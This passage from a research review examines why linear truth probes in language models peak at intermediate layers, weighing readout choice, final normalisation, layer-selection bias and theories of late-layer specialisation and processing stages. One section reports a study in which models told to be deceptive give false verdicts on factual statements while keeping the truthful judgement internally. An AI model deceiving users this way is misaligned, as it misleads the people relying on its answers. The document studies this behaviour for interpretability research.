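In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) measured where probe performance peaked in 25 models on 13 datasets. Many of the models were encoders such as BERT, which read text in both directions and begin it with a special summary token, CLS. With mean pooling, which averages the token vectors, 61.1 per cent of runs peaked early in the network. With the CLS token, 66.8 per cent peaked late. Four of the encoders had been trained further to give similar sentences similar vectors. These did best near the final layer when the probe read CLS or the last token,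 and early when it read the average. Because the models were the same in both cases, the change in readout alone shifted the peak.

Batra and colleagues' results are only suggestive for truth probes. The models in their main set have between 66 million and 581 million parameters, while most truth-probe studies use models with billions. Only four are decoder-only models, the type that truth-probe studies use, and they ran those only on multiple-choice questions. The other tasks include sentiment, news topics and paraphrases, and none involves judging whether a statement is true.

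*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), tuned the layer and the readout together on Llama-3.3-70B and chose a logistic probe on the average of all tokens at layer 33 of 80, a relative depth of 0.41. Wu and Wei's largest Qwen2.5 model also has 80 layers and is nearly the same size, but it peaked at layer 64 with a last-token readout. The readout may explain only part of this gap, because the studies also differ in model family and data, and Ying and colleagues chose the layer that worked best across different domains.

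Their tuning procedure also favoured mean pooling. They picked the five best layers using mean pooling, then compared it with the other readouts at only those layers. If a last-token probe does best at a layer outside those five, the procedure would have missed it. They also found that performance falls more sharply in the late layers of base models than in those of their chat versions. Part of the late decline that Wu and Wei measured may therefore come from their use of base models.

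Poulis and colleagues found some evidence that the reading position matters for truth probes. In one version of their experiment, they put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then read the final colon. For simple facts, the truth directions were almost at right angles to those from the bare statement. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", so that the probe read the statement's full stop, the directions were close to the original ones. Prompts that asked for a judgement also delayed the point at which truth became separable on some tasks, most strongly on F3. Wu and Wei likewise read a token some way after the statement, which fits with their late peaks.

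### Does the last layer include the final normalisation?

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, describe results that seem to contradict the late decline. They trained a logistic probe on the last token at every layer of six chat models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to tell truthful prompts from untruthful ones. They report that accuracy improves with depth and often exceeds 90 per cent in the middle-to-late layers.

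That description doesn't mention a fall at the end, but it doesn't give the last layer's accuracy either. It would also fit a curve that climbs steeply to the middle layers, stays above 90 per cent and drops two points at the end. Hong and colleagues followed the probe-training method of Yu, Zhang and Feng, who had found layers 11 to 16 best on one of the same models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and one of the same datasets, TruthfulQA. Hong and colleagues' paper is therefore weak evidence against a late decline.

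It is more useful for a detail that affects every comparison with the last layer. Between the last layer and the unembedding, the model applies one more operation, a final normalisation. For the models Hong and colleagues use, it is

norm(h) = γ ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √(‖h‖² / d),

where d is the number of entries in the vector, ‖h‖ is its length, γ is a learned list of d constants, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A study can probe the last layer's vector before or after this step. Which one it uses can depend on the software. Hugging Face's widely used transformers library returns a Llama model's final vector already normalised, while TransformerLens, which Poulis and colleagues used, gives access to both. They say that they read the residual stream, which suggests the vector before normalisation, but they don't say so explicitly.

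Multiplying by γ hardly matters to a linear probe, because the probe can adjust its weights to compensate. Dividing by RMS(h) can matter, because each sentence has its own divisor. For example, a probe ranks a true sentence and a false one correctly if its weighted sums for them are 3 and 2. If the true sentence's vector has an RMS of 2 and the false one's has an RMS of 1, normalisation changes the scores to 1.5 and 2, which reverses the ranking. For other sentences, the same step could correct a wrong ranking. The effect on AUROC depends on how much the vectors' sizes vary, and a probe retrained on the normalised vectors could recover some of the loss.

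The choice affects only the last point on the curve. It could make a late decline look larger or smaller than it is, but it can't explain a decline that starts well before the end, as in Wu and Wei's 72B model.

### Choosing the best of many layers

Picking the highest-scoring layer inflates its score, which is one reason why Marín's late declines are uncertain. An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 85 per cent at each of 32 layers, and a researcher tests every layer on the same 200 statements. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

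√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would on average be about two standard errors too high, at roughly 90 per cent. The study would then report a late decline of about five points where there was none.

The errors at different layers are far from independent, because all the layers process the same statements and neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. If the 32 layers behave like five independent ones, picking the best layer inflates its score by about 3 points. Choosing the layer on one set of statements and reporting its score on another avoids this inflation.

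Choosing the layer on training data removes the bias in the peak's height but not the uncertainty about its position. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model writes it, chose a layer this way in each of five rounds of cross-validation. In each of two combinations of model and dataset, it chose three different layers across the five rounds, most often layer 18 in one combination and layer 12 in the other. Whether the first or the second half of the network did better also varied by model.

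The measured peak also depends on the range of layers a study tests. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best depth lies between 56 and 70 per cent in all five models it tests, and calls this a universal pattern. Its method gives the model a question with one of four candidate answers, takes the vector at the last token, and rescales it to length 1. The average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers, over 50 questions, is the direction used to judge new answers. For a new question, the method picks the candidate whose vector scores highest along that direction, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

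They tried only seven depths, from 0.60 to 0.90. They didn't test any layer in the first half of the network, or the last layer. A best layer at 56 per cent is possible because 0.60 of a 16-layer model rounds down to layer 9. Their two largest models gave these accuracies on the questions they used to choose the layer:

| Relative depth | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 62.8% | 55.6% |
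| 0.65 | 75.2% | 56.0% |
| 0.70 | 82.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.75 | 75.2% | 49.6% |
| 0.80 | 74.8% | 50.9% |
| 0.85 | 73.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.90 | 68.8% | 50.4% |

The Qwen model has a clear peak within the range of depths tested. The Llama model does best at the two shallowest depths tested, so its peak could be anywhere before a relative depth of 0.65. The paper lists the Qwen model as having 32 layers, with the 22nd performing best, but Wu and Wei give 28 layers for the same size of model. If the probe read layer 22 of 28, the peak would be at 0.79.

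The results for Llama-3.2-1B are harder to interpret. The selected depth was 0.60, with about 44 per cent accuracy, but the full sweep shows 53.2 per cent at layer 12. At that layer, picking the lowest-scoring candidate is right 54.0 per cent of the time. These two figures can add up to more than 100 per cent only if all four candidates tied on at least 7 per cent of the questions, so the layer 12 result probably reflects a numerical fault. Without it, this model also does best at the shallowest depth tested.

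So the paper supports a peak before 0.75 in most of its models, but not a peak at 56 to 70 per cent in all of them. Of its two larger models, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 82.5 per cent on the selection questions to 80.0 per cent on the test questions, as expected if selection had inflated the score, but the Llama model's rose from 56.0 to 59.0 per cent.

As Marín's results already suggested, selection inflation doesn't explain why the most accurate layer so often comes before the end. A rough calculation that adds Wu and Wei's models supports this. If probes were equally accurate at every layer in the last two thirds of a model, and chance alone determined which layer scored highest, the peak would fall in the last fifth of the network about three times in ten. None of the 13 models in Wu and Wei's and Marín's tables peaks beyond 0.80 of its depth. If the models were independent, the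 chance of that would be 0.7^13, or about 1 per cent. Models from the same family, tested on the same statements, aren't fully independent, so the true chance is somewhat higher.

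## The view that final layers give up truth to predict the next token

A new probe on the last layer often does worse than one fitted several layers earlier. Differences in method can move the peak, but they don't explain this gap. One explanation is output specialisation, the view that the final layers keep what predicts the next token and lose other information, including about truth.

According to this view, training does little to make the final layers keep truth in a form that a linear probe can read. Training scores a language model only on the probabilities it gives to the next token. A single linear map, the unembedding, has to produce all of those probabilities from the limited number of entries in the last layer's vector. The truth of a finished sentence seldom determines which token follows the full stop.

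### How well the argument's steps hold

At each position in a training text, the model's loss is

−log p(next token),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to truth.

Base models are trained only to predict the next token, but chat models are trained further. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the later training of Llama 3 included a factuality stage, which generated refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently and wrongly. This training makes the output depend on whether the model knows the answer, so chat models should lose less probe accuracy in the last layers, as Ying and colleagues found.

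The unembedding gives the argument more force than it first seems to have. In Qwen3-1.7B, the final vector has 2,048 entries and the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. Each token v has its own list of weights u_v, and its score is

s_v = u_v · norm(h),

where h is the last layer's vector and norm is the final normalisation. With so many more tokens than entries, practically any change to the vector changes some of the scores. (A change that raised every score equally would make no difference, because the softmax ignores it.) A truth signal that has nothing to do with the next token does no harm in a middle layer, since later layers can ignore it or cancel it. In the last layer it goes straight into the scores and makes the predictions slightly worse.

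This view has to explain why the final layers would remove truth information, because information stays in the residual stream by default, even when later layers don't use it. One reason is that the unembedding turns the final vector into token scores, so a leftover truth signal could affect the prediction. This reason may be weak, since a truth signal can be readable even when it is a small part of the vector, and some directions probably change the scores very little.

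If the limited number of vector entries matters, models with longer vectors should lose less probe accuracy toward the output. Wu and Wei's results for Qwen2.5 models fit this prediction but support it only weakly, because the models with longer vectors are also larger and have lower probe error overall.

The claim about the token after the full stop is the hardest to judge. "The", "It" or a line break could follow either "The city of Paris is in France." or "The city of Paris is in Australia." But people sometimes correct false statements, and a text with one mistake probably has others, so truth must help prediction a little. Comparing a model's next-token probabilities after the true and false versions of the same sentence could show how much.

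If this view is right, other content that the next token doesn't need should also fade in the last layers. The late decline in probe accuracy should also shrink or disappear when the next token depends on the label the probe predicts.

### Other content that the next token does not need

Much of the evidence on content other than truth comes from text embedding, which uses a model's vectors to summarize a text's meaning, for example to sort or search documents. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 embedding tasks, covering classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The improvement averaged between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the model, and the best layer was often around the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become "overly specialized to the pretraining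 objective".

An earlier study by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), gives more exact figures for three small models. Pythia-410M averaged 49.8 per cent at the last layer and 53.3 per cent at the best layer. Mamba-130M, which isn't a transformer, averaged 46.9 and 50.9 per cent, respectively. The best layer came before the last on 96.6 per cent of tasks for Pythia and on all of them for Mamba.

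The share of tasks on which the last layer loses is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, so if all of them were equally good and luck decided which scored highest, the last layer would still lose on about 96 per cent of tasks. Luck also inflates the gap in average score if the researchers picked the best layer separately for each task. The 2025 study is less exposed to this problem because it also averages all 32 tasks at each layer. The resulting curve for each model is higher in the middle than at the end.

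Skean and colleagues also tested whether the training objective causes the mid-depth peak, using five image models to classify photographs. ViT was trained on labelled photographs, BEiT and MAE on reconstructing hidden patches of an image, and DINOv2 on altered copies of images. In all four, accuracy rose up to the last layers. The fifth model, AIM, was trained to predict the next patch in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. They conclude that next-item prediction produces the peak, whatever the type of data.

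ViT's result is unsurprising, since it trained on the kind of label that the probe predicts. BEiT and MAE are harder to explain. Reconstructing a hidden patch seems no closer to naming an object than predicting the next patch is, so if final layers specialised in any objective at the expense of everything else, these two models should also have declined. MAE may have avoided a decline because a separate decoder does the reconstruction during training. Researchers discard that decoder afterwards, and the most specialised layers may go with it. AIM is also only one model, and the five models differ in more than their objectives. In the text experiments, the advantage of intermediate layers appeared in every architecture, including BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one.

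The identity of the current token allows a more direct test. At the word "Paris", a next-token model has to predict what follows, which usually isn't "Paris" again. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) estimated how much each layer's vector revealed about the token at its own position. In a next-token model, this information fell with depth while information about the output token accumulated. In a model trained to fill in masked words, it fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers. The researchers had set up the test so that this second model's output token was always the same as its input token, so its top layers recovered the information that the output required.

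They also describe an earlier finding about recurrent networks. On a task about grammatical structure, performance improved up to a certain layer of a next-word model and then got worse, but in a translation model's encoder it improved all the way to the top layer. An encoder passes its top layer to a decoder and doesn't predict words from it directly.

Current models fit this view only partly. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token at each layer of models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered in the later layers before falling again near the end. Output specialisation predicts the final drop but doesn't explain the partial recovery before it. The middle layers, where these probes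 did worst, are also where many truth probes peak, so a layer that is poor for reading token identity can still be good for reading truth.

Rizwan and colleagues also ran embedding tasks, and their results partly conflict with those of Skean and colleagues. Performance on classification and retrieval dipped around 40 to 60 per cent of the way through their models and was usually highest in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one. Two of the models had extra training to produce good embeddings, and their performance improved sharply in the late layers, which supports the idea that the training objective shapes what late layers hold. Both groups agree that the last layer often isn't the best, but if the best one is only two or three layers earlier, very little specialisation is needed to explain the gap.

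### An estimate that falls when it should rise

If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, information about that token should be greatest at the end, but Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) found in *The Generalization Ridge* that it was not. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on sequences that count upwards in equal steps and start again from zero on reaching 13. For example, steps of 5 give 2, 7, 12, 4, 9. They paired each number with a random one as noise, and the model had to predict the last number in the sequence. They tested it on new sequences of this kind and on sequences that restarted at a different number. At each layer, they estimated how much information the vector carried about the next token and measured how often the model would be right if it answered from that layer.

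| Layer | Estimated information about the next token | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

At the last layer, the estimated information falls almost to zero, while accuracy on familiar sequences peaks. These results are incompatible if the estimate measures information in the usual sense. By Fano's inequality, a model that is right 93 per cent of the time on 13 equally likely answers must have at least about 2.1 nats of information about the answer, but the estimate is 0.019.

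The method of estimation probably causes the conflict. It doesn't try to read the token from the vector. It builds a table G_Z of how similar the layer's vectors are to one another, and another, G_Y, of how similar the embeddings of the correct next tokens are. The estimate is

I = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) − H(G_Z ∘ G_Y),

where H measures how varied a table is and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. If all the vectors in a layer were identical, every entry in G_Z would be the same. H(G_Z) would then be 0, the product would be G_Y again (after rescaling), and I would be 0. Vectors that are nearly identical give an estimate near 0, even if the small differences between them are enough to pick the right token. Chang and colleagues read the fall as compression in the final layers. The vectors may well bunch together there, but the estimate can't show that they lose information about the next token.

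Between layers 10 and 12, accuracy on familiar sequences rose by 40 points, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones fell by 7. In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues multiplied each layer's contribution to the residual stream by an adjustable factor and kept all other weights fixed. Tuning these factors on familiar data gave the final layers relatively more weight, and tuning them on unfamiliar data gave those layers less. Late layers therefore seem to make adjustments that suit the training data but transfer poorly.

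This is a slightly different kind of specialisation, because the final layers become tied to a particular dataset as well as a particular task. It could matter for truth probes tested on unfamiliar material, as Wu and Wei's were, because a last-layer truth direction might transfer less well than a mid-layer one. But Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each task, so their last layers may be more specialised than those of an ordinary language model.

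### When the next token gives the label away

Some labels are the same thing as the next token. Suppose a model has to answer "True" or "False", and the label records which it chooses. The model prefers "True" when s_True − s_False is positive. The final normalisation divides by a positive number and multiplies each entry by a constant from the list γ, so the sign of that difference is the sign of

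w · h, with w = γ ⊙ (u_True − u_False).

The difference between two words' unembedding vectors is a linear probe on the last layer that perfectly predicts the model's choice between them, so the last layer must encode that choice linearly. If a trained probe does worse there than in the middle layers, either training failed to find the right weights or the label didn't exactly match the model's choice.

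*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* tests a probe that, before Qwen3-1.7B writes anything, distinguishes 147 questions the model refused to answer from 402 it answered wrongly. Nearly all the refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the first token usually reveals the label. The probe is most accurate at the last layer, at 0.894. On a sample of the wrongly answered questions, pushing the last layer's vector along a refusal direction raised the share of replies that opened with refusal words from 10 to 97 per cent.

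Only the last vector in this experiment was taken after the final normalisation, which could have given it an unfair advantage. It doesn't seem to have done so, since a probe fitted to the same vector before normalisation scored 88.9 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent after it.

In Qwen3-1.7B, probes for whether the model's answer is correct are most accurate at layer 18 of 28, where they reach 0.824. The study's author argues that a model must represent a refusal, because it is the model's own decision, but need not represent whether its answer matches the world. This contrast between refusal and correctness fits output specialisation well, but it is weaker than the two peak layers suggest. Every layer from 10 to 28 scores within one standard deviation (0.031) of the best for correctness, so accuracy may not decline at all after layer 18.

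The results for the other two models in the study are inconclusive. In Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal probe also did best at the last layer, but it beat a classifier given only the question's text by just 2.2 points, which is within the noise. In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal probe had the largest advantage over such a classifier, 16.3 points, but it peaked at layer 19 of 26. Under the simplest version of the argument, it should have peaked at the last layer.

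In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to call each of 85 statements coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined. The statements were based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a shape that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. One probe predicted whether a statement was coherent, which is different from whether it was true. The other predicted whether the model was about to call it coherent. Both probes read the last token before the answer.

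The probe for actual coherence peaked at a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18 of 34 and ended at 0.76. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on coherent statements and the accuracy on incoherent ones. Only 17 of the statements were coherent, so misclassifying one more of them lowers the score by about 0.03, as much as the whole decline. The probe for the model's own judgement peaked at 0.92 at layer 17.

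The peak at layer 17 more likely reflects too little data than a flaw in the argument. If the model's answer starts with its verdict, as the prompt asked, a probe should be able to read that verdict almost perfectly from the last layer. But the model called only 12 statements coherent, and with 85 examples and 2,560 weights, the probe had little chance of finding the right direction at any particular layer. The score at layer 17 ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 across the five rounds of testing.

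In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used far more examples. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, one told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly, and one was neutral. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on 5,000 examples to predict the instructed answer from the last token before the reply. Under all three prompts, accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. They conclude that the model settles on its answer fairly early, keeps it through the later layers, and turns it into the opposite word near the end when told to lie.

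The mid-layer peaks in probe accuracy for the instructed answer, at layers 14 and 21, may be truth peaks. Under any one prompt, the instructed answer follows from the statement's truth. It is the same as the truth when the prompt asks for honesty and the opposite when the prompt asks for deception. A linear probe can switch from a label to its opposite by reversing the signs of its weights, so a probe for the instructed answer, trained under one prompt at a time, solves the same problem as a truth probe. The peaks are therefore weaker evidence against output specialisation than the next token's direct dependence on the answer suggests.

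The models also didn't always lie when told to. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama's verdicts still matched the facts on 10 per cent of affirmative statements and 32 per cent of negated ones, and Gemma's on 16 and 44 per cent. So Gemma gave the instructed answer on only a little more than half of the negated statements, and its last layer did not need to encode that answer. If the label had been the answer the model actually gave, a perfect linear probe would have existed at the last layer. Long and colleagues might still not have found it, because their probes had no intercept, the constant that shifts a probe's boundary.

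In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) add some support for interpreting the peak as truth. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in the same setting, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. At layer 20, next to the peak, they ranked the features by how strongly the truth probe weighted them and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. That is well above the two or three expected by chance, but most of the features the probe weighted most heavily were not among those that affected the answer most.

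A better test would keep the statements and labels the same and change only whether the next token depends on truth. A researcher could follow each statement with a question about either its truth or something unrelated, and train probes for the statement's truth at every layer, on the same final token and with as many labels as Wu and Wei used. If output specialisation is right, probe accuracy should fall much less in the late layers after the question about truth.

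### Why the middle layers would keep truth

A more general objection is that training adjusts the weights of every layer to reduce the same loss, even though that loss is computed from the last layer's output. Skean and colleagues followed Pythia-410M through its training and found that the middle layers changed the most. The middle layers shouldn't compute truth at all unless it helps predict the next token, and if it does help, the last layers shouldn't lose it.

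Truth can be useful for predicting the next token and still be absent from the final vector, because the model may need it only at an intermediate step. To answer "Is Paris in Australia?", a model must retrieve where Paris is and compare that with the question before it can raise the score for "No". Some layer must hold the result of that comparison before a later layer turns it into a score. After that, the remaining layers need only the score.

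A second reason is that later tokens can attend to the full stop's vector from every layer before the last. If a text makes a claim and calls it a mistake two sentences later, the model can predict this better by using what it computed when it processed the claim. Training therefore rewards the middle layers for making truth available at the full stop, even when truth is irrelevant to the next token. Later tokens can't attend to what the last layer writes there, so only the unembedding uses it, to predict the next token.

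Both reasons explain why the peak should come before the last layer, but not how far before. The peak is 16 layers from the end in Wu and Wei's 72B model, and in most of Marín's models more than half of the network comes after it. Later tokens could still read a truth signal in nearly all of those layers, so explaining why probes start to do worse so early requires knowing what the remaining layers do. Neurons near the output that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens may be part of the explanation.

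## The view that layers work in successive stages

Stage theory is the view that a model's layers fall into groups that do different kinds of work, one group after another. If early groups work out what a text means and later groups turn that meaning into a prediction, truth should be easiest to read between the two. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed version in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They started by removing layers from models, one at a time, to see how this affected them.

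### Deleting and swapping layers

A layer normally adds its output to the residual stream. When Lad and colleagues delete a layer, the vector skips it and goes to the next one unchanged. In a second experiment, they run two neighbouring layers in the wrong order. If the two layers compute F₁ and F₂, the normal order turns a vector h into

h + F₁(h) + F₂(h + F₁(h)),

and the swapped order turns it into

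h + F₂(h) + F₁(h + F₂(h)).

Swapping two adjacent layers has no effect if neither layer's output depends on what the other has just written. A swap therefore shows how much the two layers depend on each other, while a deletion shows how much the rest of the model depends on what one layer adds.

They deleted and swapped every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran the altered models on a million tokens of varied text. They counted how often an altered model's most likely next token matched the normal model's. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

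KL = Σ p_v · log(p_v / q_v),

where p_v and q_v are the probabilities that the normal and altered models give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two models agree exactly.

Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Changing the layers in between did much less harm, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy without retraining. Swaps did less harm than deletions. In an earlier deletion test by Belrose and colleagues, only the first layer was crucial, and losing any other barely worsened the model's predictions.

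### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements on 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5) and proposed four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletions and swaps do severe damage; attention stays on nearby tokens |
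| 2. Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probe accuracy rises, with little progress towards the next token |
| 3. Prediction ensembling | Combines features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear; the predicted distribution narrows |
| 4. Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons take over; feed-forward outputs grow |

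For the first stage, they looked for attention heads that join the pieces of a split word, such as "shenanigans". In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 makes the last token of such a word attend most strongly to the word's first token, but the head doesn't do this in ordinary token sequences. Across models, early layers also attend most to the few tokens just before the current one, and the share of attention on those tokens falls with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that this fall is ambiguous, because later layers might be attending to tokens further back or to more tokens at once.

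For the second stage, they trained a linear probe at each layer to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. They also applied the logit lens, which turns each layer's activations into a next-token prediction. Until about the middle, these predictions stayed spread over many tokens, so the models seemed to have useful information about meaning before using it to choose a next token.

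Both measurements have weaknesses. The word-sense probes never reached an accuracy of 0.65, and guessing gives 0.5, so the whole rise and fall covers a range of about 0.1. The logit lens uses weights fitted to the last layer, so it would miss a prediction that a middle layer stored along other directions, and the model would appear more uncertain than it was.

The third and fourth stages rest mainly on counts of two kinds of neuron in the feed-forward part of each layer. When a neuron has activation a, it adds a · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its fixed list of output weights. Ignoring the final normalisation, this changes the score of token v by

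a · (u_v · w_out),

where u_v is the token's list of unembedding weights. Calculating u_v · w_out for every token shows which words the neuron favours. A prediction neuron has a large positive value for a small set of tokens, such as those ending in "-ing", and values near zero for the rest. A suppression neuron has large negative values for a small set. In statistical terms, both lists have high kurtosis, which means a few extreme values, and they skew in opposite directions.

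In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and become more common after it. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Neither kind exceeds roughly 3 per cent of a layer's neurons in the GPT-2 family, but the share reaches about 25 per cent in the Phi family. The labels may also fit Llama and Qwen models less well, because their neurons can have clearly negative activations, which would turn a prediction neuron into a suppressor.

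Another experiment supports the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice before moving on to the next. Repeating a block from the second half of a model made its final predictions more concentrated on a few tokens than normal. Repeating layers 80 to 90 per cent of the way through also improved scores on some benchmarks.

### Where truth would fit

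In this view, the model builds truth as a feature in the second stage. Truth becomes readable there, along with word sense, and fades as the third stage converts features into predictions and the fourth removes leftover features. This would produce the rise and fall seen in truth-probe accuracy, but Lad and colleagues did not test it. Their own probes predicted word sense and word endings. They place truth in the second stage by citing Marks and Tegmark, and they infer from the general shape of probe-accuracy curves that models build features and later transform or compress them.

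The neuron counts also don't show that the last layers remove a truth signal. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of particular tokens. It would weaken that signal only if the vector it adds also opposed the truth direction in a way that a newly trained probe could not correct for.

Five of the map's 16 models also appear in the truth-probe sweeps, so part of the map can be checked against them. In Marín's results, probe accuracy peaks a little before the midpoint in both Llama 3.2 models, just before prediction neurons become common, as the map predicts. In Wu and Wei's three smallest Qwen2.5 models, it peaks about two thirds to three quarters of the way through, so accuracy keeps rising for some distance after the third stage begins. Wu and Wei's later reading position may have delayed the peak, but building features and predicting tokens may also overlap for much of the network.

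The last stage probably starts too late to trigger the decline. Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons only in the final few layers, while probe accuracy on the 72B Qwen2.5 model starts to fall 16 layers before the end. Lad and colleagues did not test a model of that size, so the last stage might be longer in the 72B model.

A stronger parallel to the truth curve comes from Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*. They trained a probe on Llama-2-7B to tell real words from nonsense words made by shuffling word pieces. The probe classifies each example by its four nearest neighbours in the training data, so it doesn't need a flat boundary between the two groups. Its accuracy rose from near chance in the first layers to 89 per cent at layer 13 and dropped slightly after layer 20. In another test, they split a single-token word into pieces and checked whether the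 vector at the last piece was closest to the original word. At layer 15 it was in more than 80 per cent of cases, but the rate fell in later layers. They suggest the model may by then be moving on to represent the next token. So even basic information, such as which word the model has just read, is clearest in the middle layers.

### How early detokenization happens

Later work has described the first stage more precisely than the others. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token and split them in two. Some splits, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", produce nearly the same vector in the model as the intact word, but others, such as "err" and "or" for "error", do not.

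They then replaced the output of one part of one layer in the failed word with the matching output from the successful word. The two words share their last piece, so any difference must come from the first. Replacing the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap between failure and success, more than any other single replacement. In pairs that share the first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output made almost no difference, but replacing the feed-forward output at layer 1 again closed 53 per cent of the gap. So attention brings over a signal from the first piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the second.

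The same two steps appeared at different depths in twelve models from eight families. The process takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses to mark token order, and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Across all twelve models, it occupies the first 6 to 30 per cent of layers.

In Llama-2-7B, word assembly starts about 15 layers before the peak in truth-probe accuracy, which Azaria and Mitchell found at layer 16. Difficulty assembling word pieces is therefore unlikely to explain why the peak comes so late in that model. This stage is well studied but has no sharp end. Kaplan and colleagues could usually recover the full word from its last piece after 3 to 5 layers, but some words took up to 15. Busigin and Pinter looked for the layer where assembly starts, while Kaplan and colleagues looked for the layer where the full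 word becomes readable, and the two can be far apart.

### Other ways to divide the layers

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction for the current token. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, they measured the length of the vector each layer adds relative to the length of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. They also skipped one layer at a time for the first part of a text. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what the model computed for later tokens, but skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on them, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens prediction also starts to approach the final one around the middle.

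In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues found that erasing an earlier token's vector affected the answer to an arithmetic question only up to about the middle of the network. This may help to explain why truth becomes harder to read long before the output. If later tokens stop reading the full stop's vector around the middle, training stops rewarding the model for keeping truth in it beyond that point. That would fit Marín's earlier peaks better than Wu and Wei's later ones. But the evidence comes from a few arithmetic and reasoning questions, and factual statements may behave differently.

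Another of their measurements doesn't fit the idea that late layers clear features away. They compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream. Opposite directions suggest that the layer is erasing something, and matching directions suggest that it is strengthening something already there. Much of the first half of the layers mostly erased what was there, while the second half mostly strengthened it. But the comparison covers the whole vector, so a layer could strengthen the vector overall and still cancel the small part that carries truth.

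Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose three phases called mix, compress and refine. Mixing takes up to the first 20 per cent of layers, compression lasts until about 85 per cent, and refinement takes the rest. The researchers mark the boundaries by the length of the vector at the first token of the text. Early in many models, this vector suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. Most attention heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output, so less information moves between the other tokens.

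By compression they mean that the vectors of all the tokens in a text, taken together, lie almost along one direction. They prove that one very long vector is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. The share of the total that lies along the strongest direction is then at least

(c + α) / (c + 1),

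where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. For example, if the first vector has length 1,000 and 100 others have length 1, c is 10,000 and the share is at least 0.9999, even with α at 0.

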